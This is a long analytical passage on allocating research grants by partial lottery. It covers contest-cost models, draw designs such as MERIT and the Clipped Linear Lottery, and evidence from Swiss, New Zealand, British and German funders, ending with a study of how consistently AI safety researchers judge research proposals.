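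Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove a general version of this objection. If a funder knows the probabilities that connect reviews to quality, then some fixed choice does at least as well on average as any draw. This is because a draw's expected result is an average of the expected results of the selections it might make, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. For example, a funder that tosses a coin between projects with expected values of 50 and 48 gets 49 on average, but would get 50 on average by choosing the first.

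Supporters of lotteries can accept the proof. The coin toss gave up only one unit, which may be worth losing to reduce bias and wasted effort. The funder may also have no probabilities it trusts, since it rarely learns whether a small difference in scores reflects quality or its reviewers' shared taste. The argument then depends on how much bias and wasted effort the ranking causes.

### What it costs to compete

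NIH spends little on review itself. Fang and Casadevall put the budget of its review centre at $110 million a year, less than 0.4% of the agency's roughly $30 billion. If ranking improved the research by even 1%, the gain would easily exceed that amount. The time applicants spend is a much larger burden. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, cite a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals.

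Gross and Bergstrom treat a funding round as a contest. Each researcher has a project of value v to science, and may also want the grant for private reasons, such as promotion, worth v₀. A stronger proposal has a better chance but takes more time from research. Writing also sharpens the idea, which returns a share k of the effort. The researcher picks the amount of effort that maximises

(v + v₀) × chance of funding − (1 − k) × cost of writing

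The funder wants the value of the projects it pays for, minus the research that everyone gave up to write proposals.

In a simplified case, competing for grants can use up most of the value of the research they fund. Suppose 100 researchers have projects worth from 0 to 100 units of research, spread evenly, and the funder can afford ten. The panel judges perfectly, a proposal of a given quality takes everyone the same effort to write, and nobody learns anything from writing it. A researcher whose project is worth 90 would give up as much as 90 units to win, so each of the ten winners has to spend about 90 to stay ahead. If the best 40 instead enter a draw for the ten grants, each has a one-in-four chance. A researcher at the cutoff, with a project worth 60, would spend no more than 15 units to enter, so the other entrants need to spend only 15 each.

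| | Fund the ten best | Draw ten from the best 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the funded projects | 950 | 800 |
| Research given up to write proposals | 900 | 600 |
| Net gain | 50 | 200 |
| Net gain if each grant also brings prestige worth 10 | −50 | 100 |

The draw funds worse projects on average but still leaves science better off. Prestige worsens the results in both columns because researchers compete harder for it without producing more, and the ordinary contest then does net harm. Gross and Bergstrom also prove that the net gain per grant depends on how many proposals qualify, not on how many win. If the funder could afford only five of the 40, entrants would halve their effort and the net gain per grant would still be 20.

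These numbers exaggerate the waste. Real panels make errors, which discourages researchers from polishing a proposal endlessly, and Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their own examples to data. They knew of no study comparing the efficiency of lotteries and contests, but they offer two suggestive cases. Australia's health research council halved the length of its applications, and researchers spent more time on them. Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation introduced a short first-stage proposal, and applicants' total workload hardly changed. In both cases, effort seems to have depended on the value of the grant rather than the length of the application, which fits the model, although neither funder held a lottery.

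The simplified case also implies, oddly, that drawing ten names from all 100 applicants, with no proposals, would give a net gain of 500. But the calculation holds the number of applicants fixed, and an open draw would be unlikely to attract only those 100 people. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment*, a set of slides, lists two related objections to lotteries, that they encourage less talented people to apply and that applicants put in less effort. Gross and Bergstrom count the lower effort as the main benefit. A large increase in applicants is a more serious worry, because somebody has to screen them.

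Fang and Casadevall's rule that losing applications stay in the lottery would make the pool grow even if the number of new applications stayed the same. Suppose 100 applications arrive each round, 25 pass review and ten win. The other 15 stay in, so the second draw has 40 entries and the third 55, and the chance of winning falls from 40% to 25% and then 18%. Limiting researchers to one entry would slow this, since those already waiting could not add another. Eventually, though, the funder would probably have to raise the pass mark or let old entries expire.

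### Unconventional work and what experts can see

The philosopher Shahar Avin defends lotteries as a way to protect unconventional research. He simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which each place is a possible project and its height is the project's importance. *Should we fund research randomly?* (Bedessem, 2019) summarises his result as showing that a partly random system may do better than peer review in poorly understood fields, because reviewers cannot judge in advance which projects matter. A draw directs some scientists away from the projects that already look important, which panels keep choosing.

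Bedessem replies that very few projects are so isolated that experts cannot judge them. A project's interest comes from its links to other work, including techniques that other fields need and problems outside science. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum used a bread mould to study how genes relate to enzymes. They grew it without certain nutrients, choosing vitamins that mattered to food companies so that the same experiments would also help to measure vitamins in food. A reviewer who knew both fields could have seen that the project served two purposes. On this view, two proposals that look equally good to a geneticist may not be equal.

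This is a better argument for consulting more kinds of expert than for trusting a panel's ranking. Bedessem agrees that a small panel from one discipline will miss many of these links, and would prefer a vote among many scientists, perhaps joined by citizens. He concedes that some rare subjects might disappear under such a system. Counting links favours work that suits what others are already doing, which is the tendency Avin wants to offset. But Avin's argument also has a gap, because reviewers who dislike unconventional proposals may reject them at the screening, before the draw takes place.

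### Whether people would accept chance

A lottery with equal odds gives an outstanding proposal no better chance than one that barely passed. The Justice Everywhere post uses the philosopher John Broome's idea that a fair system satisfies claims in proportion to their strength. If the outstanding proposal has the stronger claim, equal chances are unfair to its author. This objection is weak when the proposals in the draw are nearly tied, and a funder can answer it by giving better proposals better odds.

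Taxpayers might object to any funding lottery. Fang and Casadevall point out that the United States has used lotteries for military conscription, charter school places and residence permits. But those lotteries divided burdens or places among people with similar claims, whereas the public pays for research to get results. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, admit that politics is a major barrier, because agencies are reluctant to say that peer review cannot reliably rank applications. Scientists seem more open to the idea, as Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which most researchers with doctorates supported some randomness.

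An open draw would at least make the shortage of money visible. The National Science Foundation once rated 68% of its applications meritorious and funded only a third of those. Fang and Casadevall hope that politicians who saw such odds would spend more on research. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that universities might also stop treating grants as proof of merit when they decide on promotions.

### Three places to put the draw

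The strength of most of these arguments depends on the stage at which the funder draws lots. In a tie-break draw, the panel ranks proposals as usual, and the funder draws only among those near the funding line that reviewers cannot tell apart. A funder can also draw among all proposals that pass screening, or draw first and review only the proposals selected.

*Funding lotteries for research grant allocation* (Feliciani, Luo and Shankar, 2024) lists SNSF and the UK's Natural Environment Research Council among the funders that draw lots to break ties. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy draw lots among all the proposals their reviewers consider fundable. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation funds some favourites directly and chooses the rest by lot. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025)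 studies a German funder that drew lots before review. CoARA's *Assessment lotteries*, a guide for organisations reforming research assessment, mentions a variant in which a lottery decides who may submit, which would spare the losers from writing a full proposal.

Suppose a funder can pay for three of ten proposals, scored from 1 to 9 (9 is best). The panel is unsure of every score, so each has a plausible range of half a point either way. If two proposals' ranges overlap, either could rank higher.

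- In the tie-break draw, the line is the third-highest score, 6.5. The funder pays for any proposal whose whole range lies above the line and draws among those whose range includes it.
- In the draw after screening, every proposal that scores at least 4.5 has the same chance.
- In the draw before review, five proposals come up, the panel reads only those, and the best three win. The scores in the table are then the ones the panel would give if it read everything.

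| Proposal | Score (range) | Possible ranks | Tie-break draw | Draw after screening | Draw before review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 (7.9–8.9) | 1 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| B | 7.1 (6.6–7.6) | 2–5 | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| C | 6.5 (6.0–7.0) | 2–5 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| D | 6.4 (5.9–6.9) | 2–5 | 33% | 43% | 48% |
| E | 6.2 (5.7–6.7) | 2–5 | 33% | 43% | 42% |
| F | 5.1 (4.6–5.6) | 6–7 | 0 | 43% | 32% |
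| G | 4.7 (4.2–5.2) | 6–8 | 0 | 43% | 20% |
| H | 4.0 (3.5–4.5) | 7–9 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| I | 3.2 (2.7–3.7) | 8–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| J | 2.5 (2.0–3.0) | 9–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only C, D and E enter the tie-break draw, for a single grant. In Feliciani and colleagues' simulations, tie-break draws were about as good as ordinary peer review at picking the proposals that panels thought best, and about as fair. They are therefore easy to defend, but they leave most of the bias in place, and applicants still have nearly as much reason to over-prepare.

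Seven proposals enter the draw after screening. Drawing among all seven limits the panel's influence far more, but 29% of the time G wins and A loses, even though G's highest plausible score is well below A's lowest.

In this design, all ten proposals enter a draw before review, and the panel reads only the five that are drawn. This halves the panel's reading, and better proposals still have a better chance of being funded, but A has a 50% chance of not being read at all. This design is also the most vulnerable to a flood of applications. If ten more proposals like J arrived and the panel still read five, A's chance of being read would fall from 50% to 25%. In the other two designs, the panel would have to read all the extra proposals, but none of them would reach the draw.

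### Setting the odds

Goldberg and colleagues object that funders set the odds in such draws by rules of thumb. Their alternative, MERIT, suits a funder that trusts its ranges but not the exact scores inside them. It chooses the odds that maximise how many of the three best proposals the funder can expect to pick if the true order is the least favourable one the ranges allow. It also follows a dominance rule that if one proposal's whole range lies above another's, the weaker one can win only if the stronger one does too, so G could never win without A.

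In the example, A is certainly among the best three proposals, and any two of B, C, D and E could be the others. A funder that takes A, B and C funds only one of the best three if they are actually A, D and E. The tie-break draw guarantees funding at least 1.67 of the best three on average. MERIT funds A and gives B, C, D and E a 50% chance each, which raises the guaranteed average to 2.

The drawback of this guarantee is that MERIT uses only whether ranges overlap, so it gives B and E the same odds even though B scored almost a point higher and their ranges barely overlap. A funder that believes its scores contain some information about B and E would do better on average to favour B. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend MERIT for cases where no trustworthy probabilities exist.

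Under rules built on ranges, a small change in one score can also greatly change other proposals' chances, although a lottery is supposed to make small differences matter less. Suppose one reviewer rates C slightly more generously, and its score rises by 0.15. The line in the tie-break draw rises to 6.65, which is now inside B's range. B loses its guaranteed grant and joins C, D and E in a draw for two grants. B's chance has halved although no reviewer has changed their mind about it, and D and E have better chances because C's score rose.

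Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, therefore put a limit on these jumps. When review scores change, the total change in everyone's chances may not exceed a fixed multiple of the change in scores. Their Clipped Linear Lottery satisfies this by raising a proposal's chance in a straight line with its score:

chance = w × score + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 as 1

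The funder chooses the slope w and then sets b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. A steep slope comes close to ordinary ranking, while a flat slope comes close to a draw among all applicants. With w at 0.5, the same change in C's score has a much smaller effect.

| Proposal | Tie-break draw | After C gains 0.15 | Clipped Linear Lottery | After C gains 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
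| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| C | 33.3% | 50% | 47.5% | 53.1% |
| D | 33.3% | 50% | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| E | 33.3% | 50% | 32.5% | 30.6% |

The Clipped Linear Lottery comes close to the smallest possible worst-case loss of quality among rules that respect a given limit on jumps. Tightening the limit can still increase that loss, since halving the slope doubles its guaranteed upper bound. Better proposals also get better odds, which partly answers the complaint about unequal claims.

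The rise in C's score doesn't change the funding chances under MERIT, but those chances can jump too. If B's score rose by 0.15 instead, B's range would lie entirely above E's. MERIT would then fund B for certain and reject E, although each had a 50% chance before. In reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing one review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, under either MERIT or the Swiss tie-break rule.

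Funding one more grant can also lower some proposals' chances. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to real scores from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. This can happen when the extra grant moves the funding line into a crowded part of the ranking, so that many more proposals enter the draw. MERIT has the same flaw, but under the Clipped Linear Lottery an extra grant never lowers any proposal's chance.

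No selection method can always satisfy both the dominance rule and the limit on jumps. If the ranges are narrow enough that none overlap, the dominance rule forces the funder to take the top three, and a tiny change that swaps third and fourth place moves a whole grant from one applicant to another. A funder has to decide which it would rather explain to a rejected applicant, losing a grant over a tiny change or losing it to a clearly weaker proposal.

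## What the Swiss, New Zealand and other lotteries have shown

Funders in Switzerland, New Zealand, Britain, Germany and Austria have tried these designs on real applicants. They have found that lotteries are workable and that many applicants accept them. It is not yet clear whether a lottery funds better or worse research than a panel would have chosen, and most of the schemes are too small to detect a difference.

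### A last resort in Switzerland

SNSF first drew lots in Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends researchers abroad for up to two years soon after their doctorate. After a pilot from 2018 to 2020, it allowed tie-break draws in all its schemes from 2021, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. Someone writes the numbers of the tied proposals on slips of paper, puts each slip in an opaque capsule, and draws the capsules one by one from a clear bowl on camera. The decision letter tells applicants if chance decided their case. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that random decisions must be transparent and credible.

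The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) decides few awards by lottery. In its August 2019 fellowship round, eight of 134 applications (6%) went into a draw, and four of them won (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021, *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*). When SNSF first used lots for ordinary project grants, in March 2021, the draw affected nine of 278 proposals (3%).

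In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, Trentacosti (2021) interviewed Marco Bieri of the SNSF about how people reacted to its draw. He said that applicants asked mostly technical questions and that nobody objected to the draw itself. Panel members were more doubtful at first. Some people feared for the foundation's reputation or thought that chance had no place in a merit-based system, but the panels came to trust the draw with experience. This is the funder's own impression, and applicants may be reluctant to criticise an organisation whose money they need.

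### How the Swiss model decides who enters the draw

In the pilot, a panel could draw lots when it could not decide. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed a statistical model to identify such cases consistently. Several of them worked for the foundation, which has since made the model part of its standard procedure, according to the SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*.

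The model first splits each panel member's vote into four parts:

vote = average of all votes + quality of the proposal + leniency of the member + error

If one member usually votes half a point below everyone else, the model treats a 4 from that member roughly like a 4.5 from a colleague.

Votes never settle a proposal's quality exactly, so the model estimates a range of plausible values for it. The range is narrower when more members vote and when their votes agree. From these ranges, the model calculates the probability that any one proposal is better than any other, and uses the probabilities to work out each proposal's expected rank:

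expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is better

Suppose a funder can afford two of four proposals, W, X, Y and Z. Its panel has rated them on a scale from 1 to 6 (6 is best), and each estimate of quality has a standard error of 0.2. The probability of really being better than W is 8% for X, 4% for Y and almost zero for Z. W's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, or 1.12.

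| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | Middle half of plausible ranks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5.0 | 1.12 | 1 | Funded |
| X | 4.6 | 2.29 | 2–3 | Draw |
| Y | 4.5 | 2.62 | 2–3 | Draw |
| Z | 3.9 | 3.98 | 4 | Rejected |

The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the funder can afford, which here is X's 2.29. Each proposal has an uncertainty interval covering the middle half of its plausible ranks, and it enters the draw if that interval includes the funding line. X and Y therefore enter the draw for the second grant, although X has the higher estimated quality.

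Heyard and colleagues applied the model to the fellowship round of February 2020, in which five panels discussed 79 of 181 applications. It found four nearly tied proposals for two grants in medicine, and another four for two grants in science and engineering. It found no such group in biology, the social sciences or the humanities.

These groups are small partly because SNSF uses a 50% interval. Heyard and colleagues call this "a political choice", because lotteries are controversial and a wider interval would put more proposals in the draw. As a result, SNSF can fund a proposal outright even if, according to the model, it has almost a one in four chance of belonging below the funding line. With a 90% interval, that chance could be no higher than one in twenty.

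The intervals probably also understate the uncertainty. They reflect disagreement among voting members, who had all heard the same discussion. In the American mock panels, discussion brought members of the same panel into close agreement but did not bring different panels closer to agreeing with each other. If a Swiss discussion leads everyone to make the same mistake about a proposal, the model counts the mistake as part of the proposal's quality and narrows the interval. SNSF's hidden voting helps, but according to an SNSF factsheet, the chair may ask members to justify votes three or more points from the nearer of the two lead reviewers' recommendations. This may discourage members from voting independently.

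Heyard and colleagues tested whether the model ranks proposals better than a simple average by simulating 500 competitions in which ten members scored 50 proposals and some votes were missing. The mean squared error in a proposal's rank fell from 4.3 with simple averages to 3.7 with the model, which is a drop in typical error (the square root) from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The model therefore summarised votes modestly better, but because the simulated members were all trying to estimate the same true quality, the simulation cannot show that its ranking is any better at predicting good research.

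### What happens without the panel meeting

Bieri and colleagues also used the fellowship pilot to simulate a cheaper procedure. In the official procedure, two panel members scored each of the 134 applications. SNSF then funded 37 and rejected 30 without discussion, and the panels met to decide on the other 67. In the simulation, a third expert from outside the panel also scored each application. The average of the three scores determined which applications would be funded, with lots drawn to break ties at the funding line.

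The simplified procedure gave the same result as the official one for 80.6% of applicants (95% interval 73.9% to 87.3%). Thirteen applicants who had won fellowships would have lost them, and thirteen others would have won. Some agreement was expected, because the two procedures shared two of their three reviews and each funded 54% of applicants, a rate at which random selection would have produced the same result about half the time. For the 67 applications that the panels discussed, agreement was only 64.2%, compared with about 50% by chance.

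Even so, replacing the meeting may change no more decisions than using a different panel would. Bieri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two independent panels reviewed the same applications and agreed on 65% to 83% of them.

Leaving out the third expert raised the agreement between the simplified result and the official decision to 86.6%. The official decision began with the two panel members' scores, so adding an outsider's view could easily make the simplified result differ from it, whether or not the outsider was right. The match rate measures how closely the new procedure reproduces the old one, not which of them picks better researchers, so the increase doesn't show that an extra opinion makes the selection worse.

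The savings from skipping panel meetings are clearer. SNSF would have saved about US$91,000, or 55% of the evaluation costs, and 31 hours of meetings across its two fellowship rounds in 2019. Applicants would have heard at least a month earlier. But more decisions would have depended on chance, because averages of so few scores often tie. Lots would have decided 19 cases with three reviews per application, or 23 with two, compared with eight cases when panels met.

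The meetings also seem to have helped women slightly. The official procedure funded 29 of the 48 women who applied, compared with 27 under the three-review version and 25 under the two-review version. Bieri and colleagues think panels may have taken women's under-representation in some fields into account, but with so few applicants, the difference could be due to chance.

### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

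The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, longer than any other major government funder. The grants are worth NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years and are meant for ideas that could transform a field but lack the supporting data other schemes require. Explorer Grants account for about 2% of the council's spending.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme worked in its early years. Applicants submitted six pages without their names. Three panel members each voted yes or no on whether the idea was potentially transformative and whether it was viable, and an application with at least two yes votes passed. Staff then used a spreadsheet to assign a random number to each passing application, and funded them in the order of those numbers until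 the money ran out.

| Year | Applications | Passed screening | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 |

The screening for New Zealand's Explorer Grants rejected 78% of applications, while only 8% lost in the draw. In 2016 and 2018 the Health Research Council could fund every application that passed the screening, so no draw was needed. Whether an application won a grant therefore depended mostly on the opinion of the three experts who screened it.

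The Health Research Council of New Zealand has since changed the scheme. Its *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024) added a third test, whether the research is likely to advance Māori health, and stated that the council would not score or rank applications. According to its *2026 Explorer Grants*, the council replaced committee meetings with independent online scoring in the next round but kept the random draw among applications that met the criteria. The University of Auckland reports that seven of its projects won grants in 2026.

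### What the applicants thought

Liu and colleagues surveyed people who had applied for Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019, and 126 of 325 (39%) responded. Of these, 63% thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award the grants and 25% did not. For other types of grant, 40% favoured using a lottery and 37% were against it. Several respondents said they would accept a lottery if the funder first awarded grants to the outstanding applications and drew lots only among the rest, which is close to what Germany's Volkswagen Foundation does.

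Applicants' views of the lottery depended on their own results. Among those who applied from 2013 to 2018, 18 of 23 winners (78%) found the lottery acceptable, compared with 21 of 48 (44%) whom the panel had rejected. Only five applicants who had lost in the draw responded, and three of them approved. Winners were far more likely to return the survey. If nonrespondents held the same views as respondents with the same result, approval among all applicants from those years would be about 50%, rather than the 55% among those who answered.

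The 2019 applicants' answers are more informative, because 68% of them responded and they did so before they knew whether they had won. The published totals imply that 37 of the 50 respondents (74%) found the lottery acceptable. They had all just chosen to apply to a scheme that used a lottery, so researchers in general may be less favourable.

The survey gives little evidence that lotteries save applicants time. Three-quarters of respondents said the draw did not change how long they spent on the application, and only 16% said they spent less. The typical application took ten days. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, a lottery reduces effort by letting many more proposals qualify. Here, about four in five proposals failed the screening, so applicants still had a strong reason to work on them.

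Many more respondents, 89%, approved of anonymity. Some doubted that it could work in a country with so few researchers in each field. The council asked panel members to step aside if they thought they recognised an applicant.

### Why 88 researchers were too few

New Zealand's draw also allowed the first randomised experiment on the effect of medical research funding. Chance alone decides which of the applications that passed the same screening are funded, so the funded and unfunded groups should be alike on average in talent, ambition and the quality of their ideas. Any later difference larger than chance would produce is therefore due to the grant. Studies that instead compare researchers just above and just below a funding line have to assume that the two groups are similar.

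In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024), Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those with a grant published 0.95 times as many papers as those without (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The grants could therefore have cut the number of papers by a third or raised it by more than a third. Philip Clarke, who worked on the study, called the results "inconclusive" in an account published by HERC, his research centre at Oxford, but considered the study an important proof of concept.

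A calculation shows how little a study of this size can detect. Suppose two groups of n researchers each, and measure results in standard deviations. The standard error of the difference between the group averages is √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance, the true difference must be about 2.8 times as large:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2/n)

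With two equal groups of 44, this is 2.8 × √(2/44), or about 0.6 standard deviations. An effect that large would lift the typical researcher from the middle of the field to above about 73% of it, which is a lot to expect from a small two-year grant. Solving for n gives the number needed to detect a more plausible effect of 0.2:

n = 2 × (2.8/0.2)² = 392

A funder would therefore need about 390 winners and as many losers, nearly nine times as many people as the New Zealand study had.

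The actual comparison may have been even weaker. Only 30 applications lost a draw between 2013 and 2019, and winners from 2016 and 2018 had no losers to compare with. If the 88 researchers split into 58 winners and 30 losers, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.63. Losers could also apply again, and some may have found other funding, which would make the groups more alike. At the 2019 rate of nine losers a year, the scheme would need more than 40 years to produce 390 losers.

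Papers may also be the wrong thing to count. At the rate Jacob and Lefgren estimated for NIH grants, an Explorer Grant would add only about 0.06 papers, which no study of realistic size could detect. A count of papers could miss a project that showed a radical idea does not work.

### Who applies and who wins at the British Academy

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has data on many more applications. Since 2022 it has awarded its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, by lottery among the applications that its assessors consider good enough. In the first year, it assessed 1,702 applications in two rounds, 32% more than the year before, according to the British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023).

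The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications per round had risen by about 70%, from some 600 to over 1,100, and that about 60% passed the screening each time. It also announced that the trial would continue until 2028. The rise fits the worry that lotteries attract more applicants. The trial was supposed to reduce the burden on assessors, but with 70% more applications, they would have to spend about 40% less time on each one to keep their total workload the same. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, one of the scheme's funders, said that the burden had fallen but gave no figures.

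The academy's main result so far is that applicants and winners have become more diverse.

| Background | Share of applications, before → after | Share of awards, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

Most of the change in awards came from the change in applications. If Asian applicants had kept the same success relative to everyone else, the rise in their applications would have increased their share of awards from 11% to about 16%. The actual share was 17%. The lottery may still have contributed by encouraging people to apply who had expected a panel to overlook them. But the academy compared different years rather than running a conventional competition alongside the lottery, so other changes in those years could also explain the rise.

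Both groups still win a smaller share of awards than of applications. If these gaps are not just luck or rounding, they must arise at the screening, either from bias or from real differences between applications.

The academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). That is plausible, since losing a draw is easier to bear than being told one's idea was not good enough. The trial has also brought awards to institutions that had rarely or never won one, but the share going to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London or working independently rose only from 85% to 87%.

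Nobody yet knows how the lottery has affected the quality of research. The academy says that three years were too short to judge, because each grant can last two. If assessors' scores correlated 0.2 with results, choosing the best-scored fifth of applications would produce projects roughly 0.15 standard deviations better on average than drawing the same number at random from the top 60%. To detect a difference that small, the academy would need about 700 projects chosen by each method.

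Luebber and colleagues also found a change in who wins at a German foundation for innovation in university teaching, where drawing lots before review was associated with a higher share of women among the winners. Here too the draw itself cannot favour women, but it could raise their share by leaving biased reviewers fewer decisions to make or by encouraging more women to apply. Only the first explanation would mean that the usual review had been unfair to the women who already applied.

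### Favourites and lots side by side

The Volkswagen Foundation's programme "Experiment!" could provide more evidence about experts' judgement, because its jury picked some projects directly and a lottery chose others from the remaining good applications. The programme chose 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*. If the jury could recognise the best ideas, its picks should do better than the projects chosen by lot.

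The Volkswagen Foundation commissioned an evaluation for 2018 to 2022. In a first report, Röbbecke and Simon (2020) describe 29 grantees, 17 chosen by the jury and 12 by lot. One turned the grant down, and 25 of the other 28 answered a questionnaire. The foundation reports a high level of acceptance for the lottery. However, people who have just received money tend to be less critical of how it was awarded, and acceptance does not show whether the jury chose well.

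With groups of 17 and 12, even a full comparison of results could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. If the jury's favourites were 0.2 standard deviations better, the comparison would detect this about one time in twelve. The Austrian Science Fund's "1000 Ideas" programme also allows such a comparison, but its groups are small too. *An almost fair system under stress*, in Horizons, reports that reviewers choose twelve projects and twelve more are drawn by lot from the other high-quality applications. At twelve of each per round, the programme would need 33 rounds to reach 390 of each kind. The Austrian and German funders could reach that number sooner by agreeing on a common measure of success and pooling their projects.

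A jury's favourites may also receive more attention from the funder or more prestige, which could help them whatever the merit of their ideas. A funder could prevent this by not telling grantees or the public which projects won by lot, but that would conflict with the openness that the SNSF considers important.

### What a draw can and cannot test

Comparing the winners and losers of a draw tests the effect of funding, not the panel's judgement, because both groups passed the same panel and were then separated at random. Even if New Zealand had found that its grants doubled researchers' output, its experts could still have rejected all the best ideas before the draw. The experts could also have chosen the best researchers in the country and the grants still have had no effect, because those researchers would have done equally well without the money.

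To test its panel, a funder has to keep the scores that experts gave before the draw and compare them with the results of the randomly funded projects. The usual studies of funded grants are weaker because staff may have hand-picked the low-scoring projects that received money. A draw that ignores the scores rules this out.

Suppose 800 researchers' proposals pass a screening, and the funder records a score for each and then funds half of them by lottery. Years later, the funder rates the value of what each researcher produced.

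| | Funded | Not funded |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the upper half | 60 | 50 |
| Score in the lower half | 45 | 35 |

Here the scores predict results well. Researchers in the upper half did better than those in the lower half by 15, but the gap was the same with or without a grant, and the money added 10 in both halves. The panel could recognise strong researchers but not where a grant would make the most difference. A funder that cares only about the difference its money makes would have done just as well by drawing lots. If unfunded researchers in the upper half had produced only 40 instead of 50, the grant would have added 20 there, and the funder would have had good reason to follow the scores. Studies of funded projects alone cannot distinguish these two cases because they lack the results for unfunded researchers, shown in the right-hand column.

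With 800 researchers, the funder could reliably detect an average funding effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For the last comparison, the difference between the grant's effects in the two halves would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations to be detected as reliably.

The existing lotteries differ in how useful they could be for such tests. The SNSF keeps detailed scores, but it deliberately limits its draws to proposals with nearly the same score, which leaves almost no variation to compare. With eight or nine proposals in a draw, it would also take around 90 draws to collect the 780 or so proposals needed to detect even a funding effect of 0.2. New Zealand's lottery includes a wider mix of proposals, but for years the council recorded only yes or no votes. Those votes would still allow a crude test of whether applications with three yes votes turned out better than those with two. The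 online scoring that began in 2026 could allow a better test if the council records more than a yes or no and keeps the results.

The British Academy has the best opportunity to measure the effect of funding and test whether grades predict results. It reports that its 2025–26 round produced 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If about 60% passed the screening again, roughly 500 applicants passed but lost the draw. Comparing them with the winners from this round alone could detect a funding effect of a little over 0.2 standard deviations. If assessors graded every application that passed, about 190 funded projects would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 between grades and results, and about 780 to detect one of 0.1. The weaker correlation is more realistic because the screening removes the worst applications, so the academy would need to combine three or four rounds of that size.

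None of these designs can show how much promising research the experts screen out, because rejected proposals never enter the draw. A funder could find out by giving some of those proposals a small chance of winning. The Clipped Linear Lottery could do this if the chance of winning rose slowly enough with score that even poorly scored proposals had some chance. Researchers would know each proposal's odds, so they could give more weight to the few low-scoring winners to account for the many low-scoring proposals that lost.

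Another option is to compare whole selection procedures. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* sketches a trial for a British programme that evaluates health treatments and receives several hundred applications a year. A lottery would choose among the applications in one group that external reviewers rate as fundable, while a committee would discuss the other group and choose as usual. The trial would compare the benefits to patients from each group's funded projects, based on the number of patients treated and the years of healthy life they gained.

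This would directly test whether the committee's choices are better than chance. It would also measure something closer to the purpose of the research than citations do. But one very successful treatment could outweigh all the other projects in its group, so the trial might need far more projects than the usual formula suggests. Applicants would also have to agree to take part, and some of the strongest might instead apply to a funder that does not draw lots.

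## How well AI safety and machine-learning researchers judge research

Studies of NIH have published panel scores alongside later results, but no funder of AI safety research seems to have done so. The closest evidence is about how AI researchers judge proposals, ideas and papers outside a grant panel.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected human judgements of AI safety proposals to test whether AI models can judge such proposals. They used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 (worst) to 5, and four of them scored each proposal.

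The four researchers first scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements before its members revised their scores. They also rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Guessing would give 50%.

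| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If their scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. The sample is small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25, and AI safety researchers may agree about as much as grant reviewers in Norway or Britain do.

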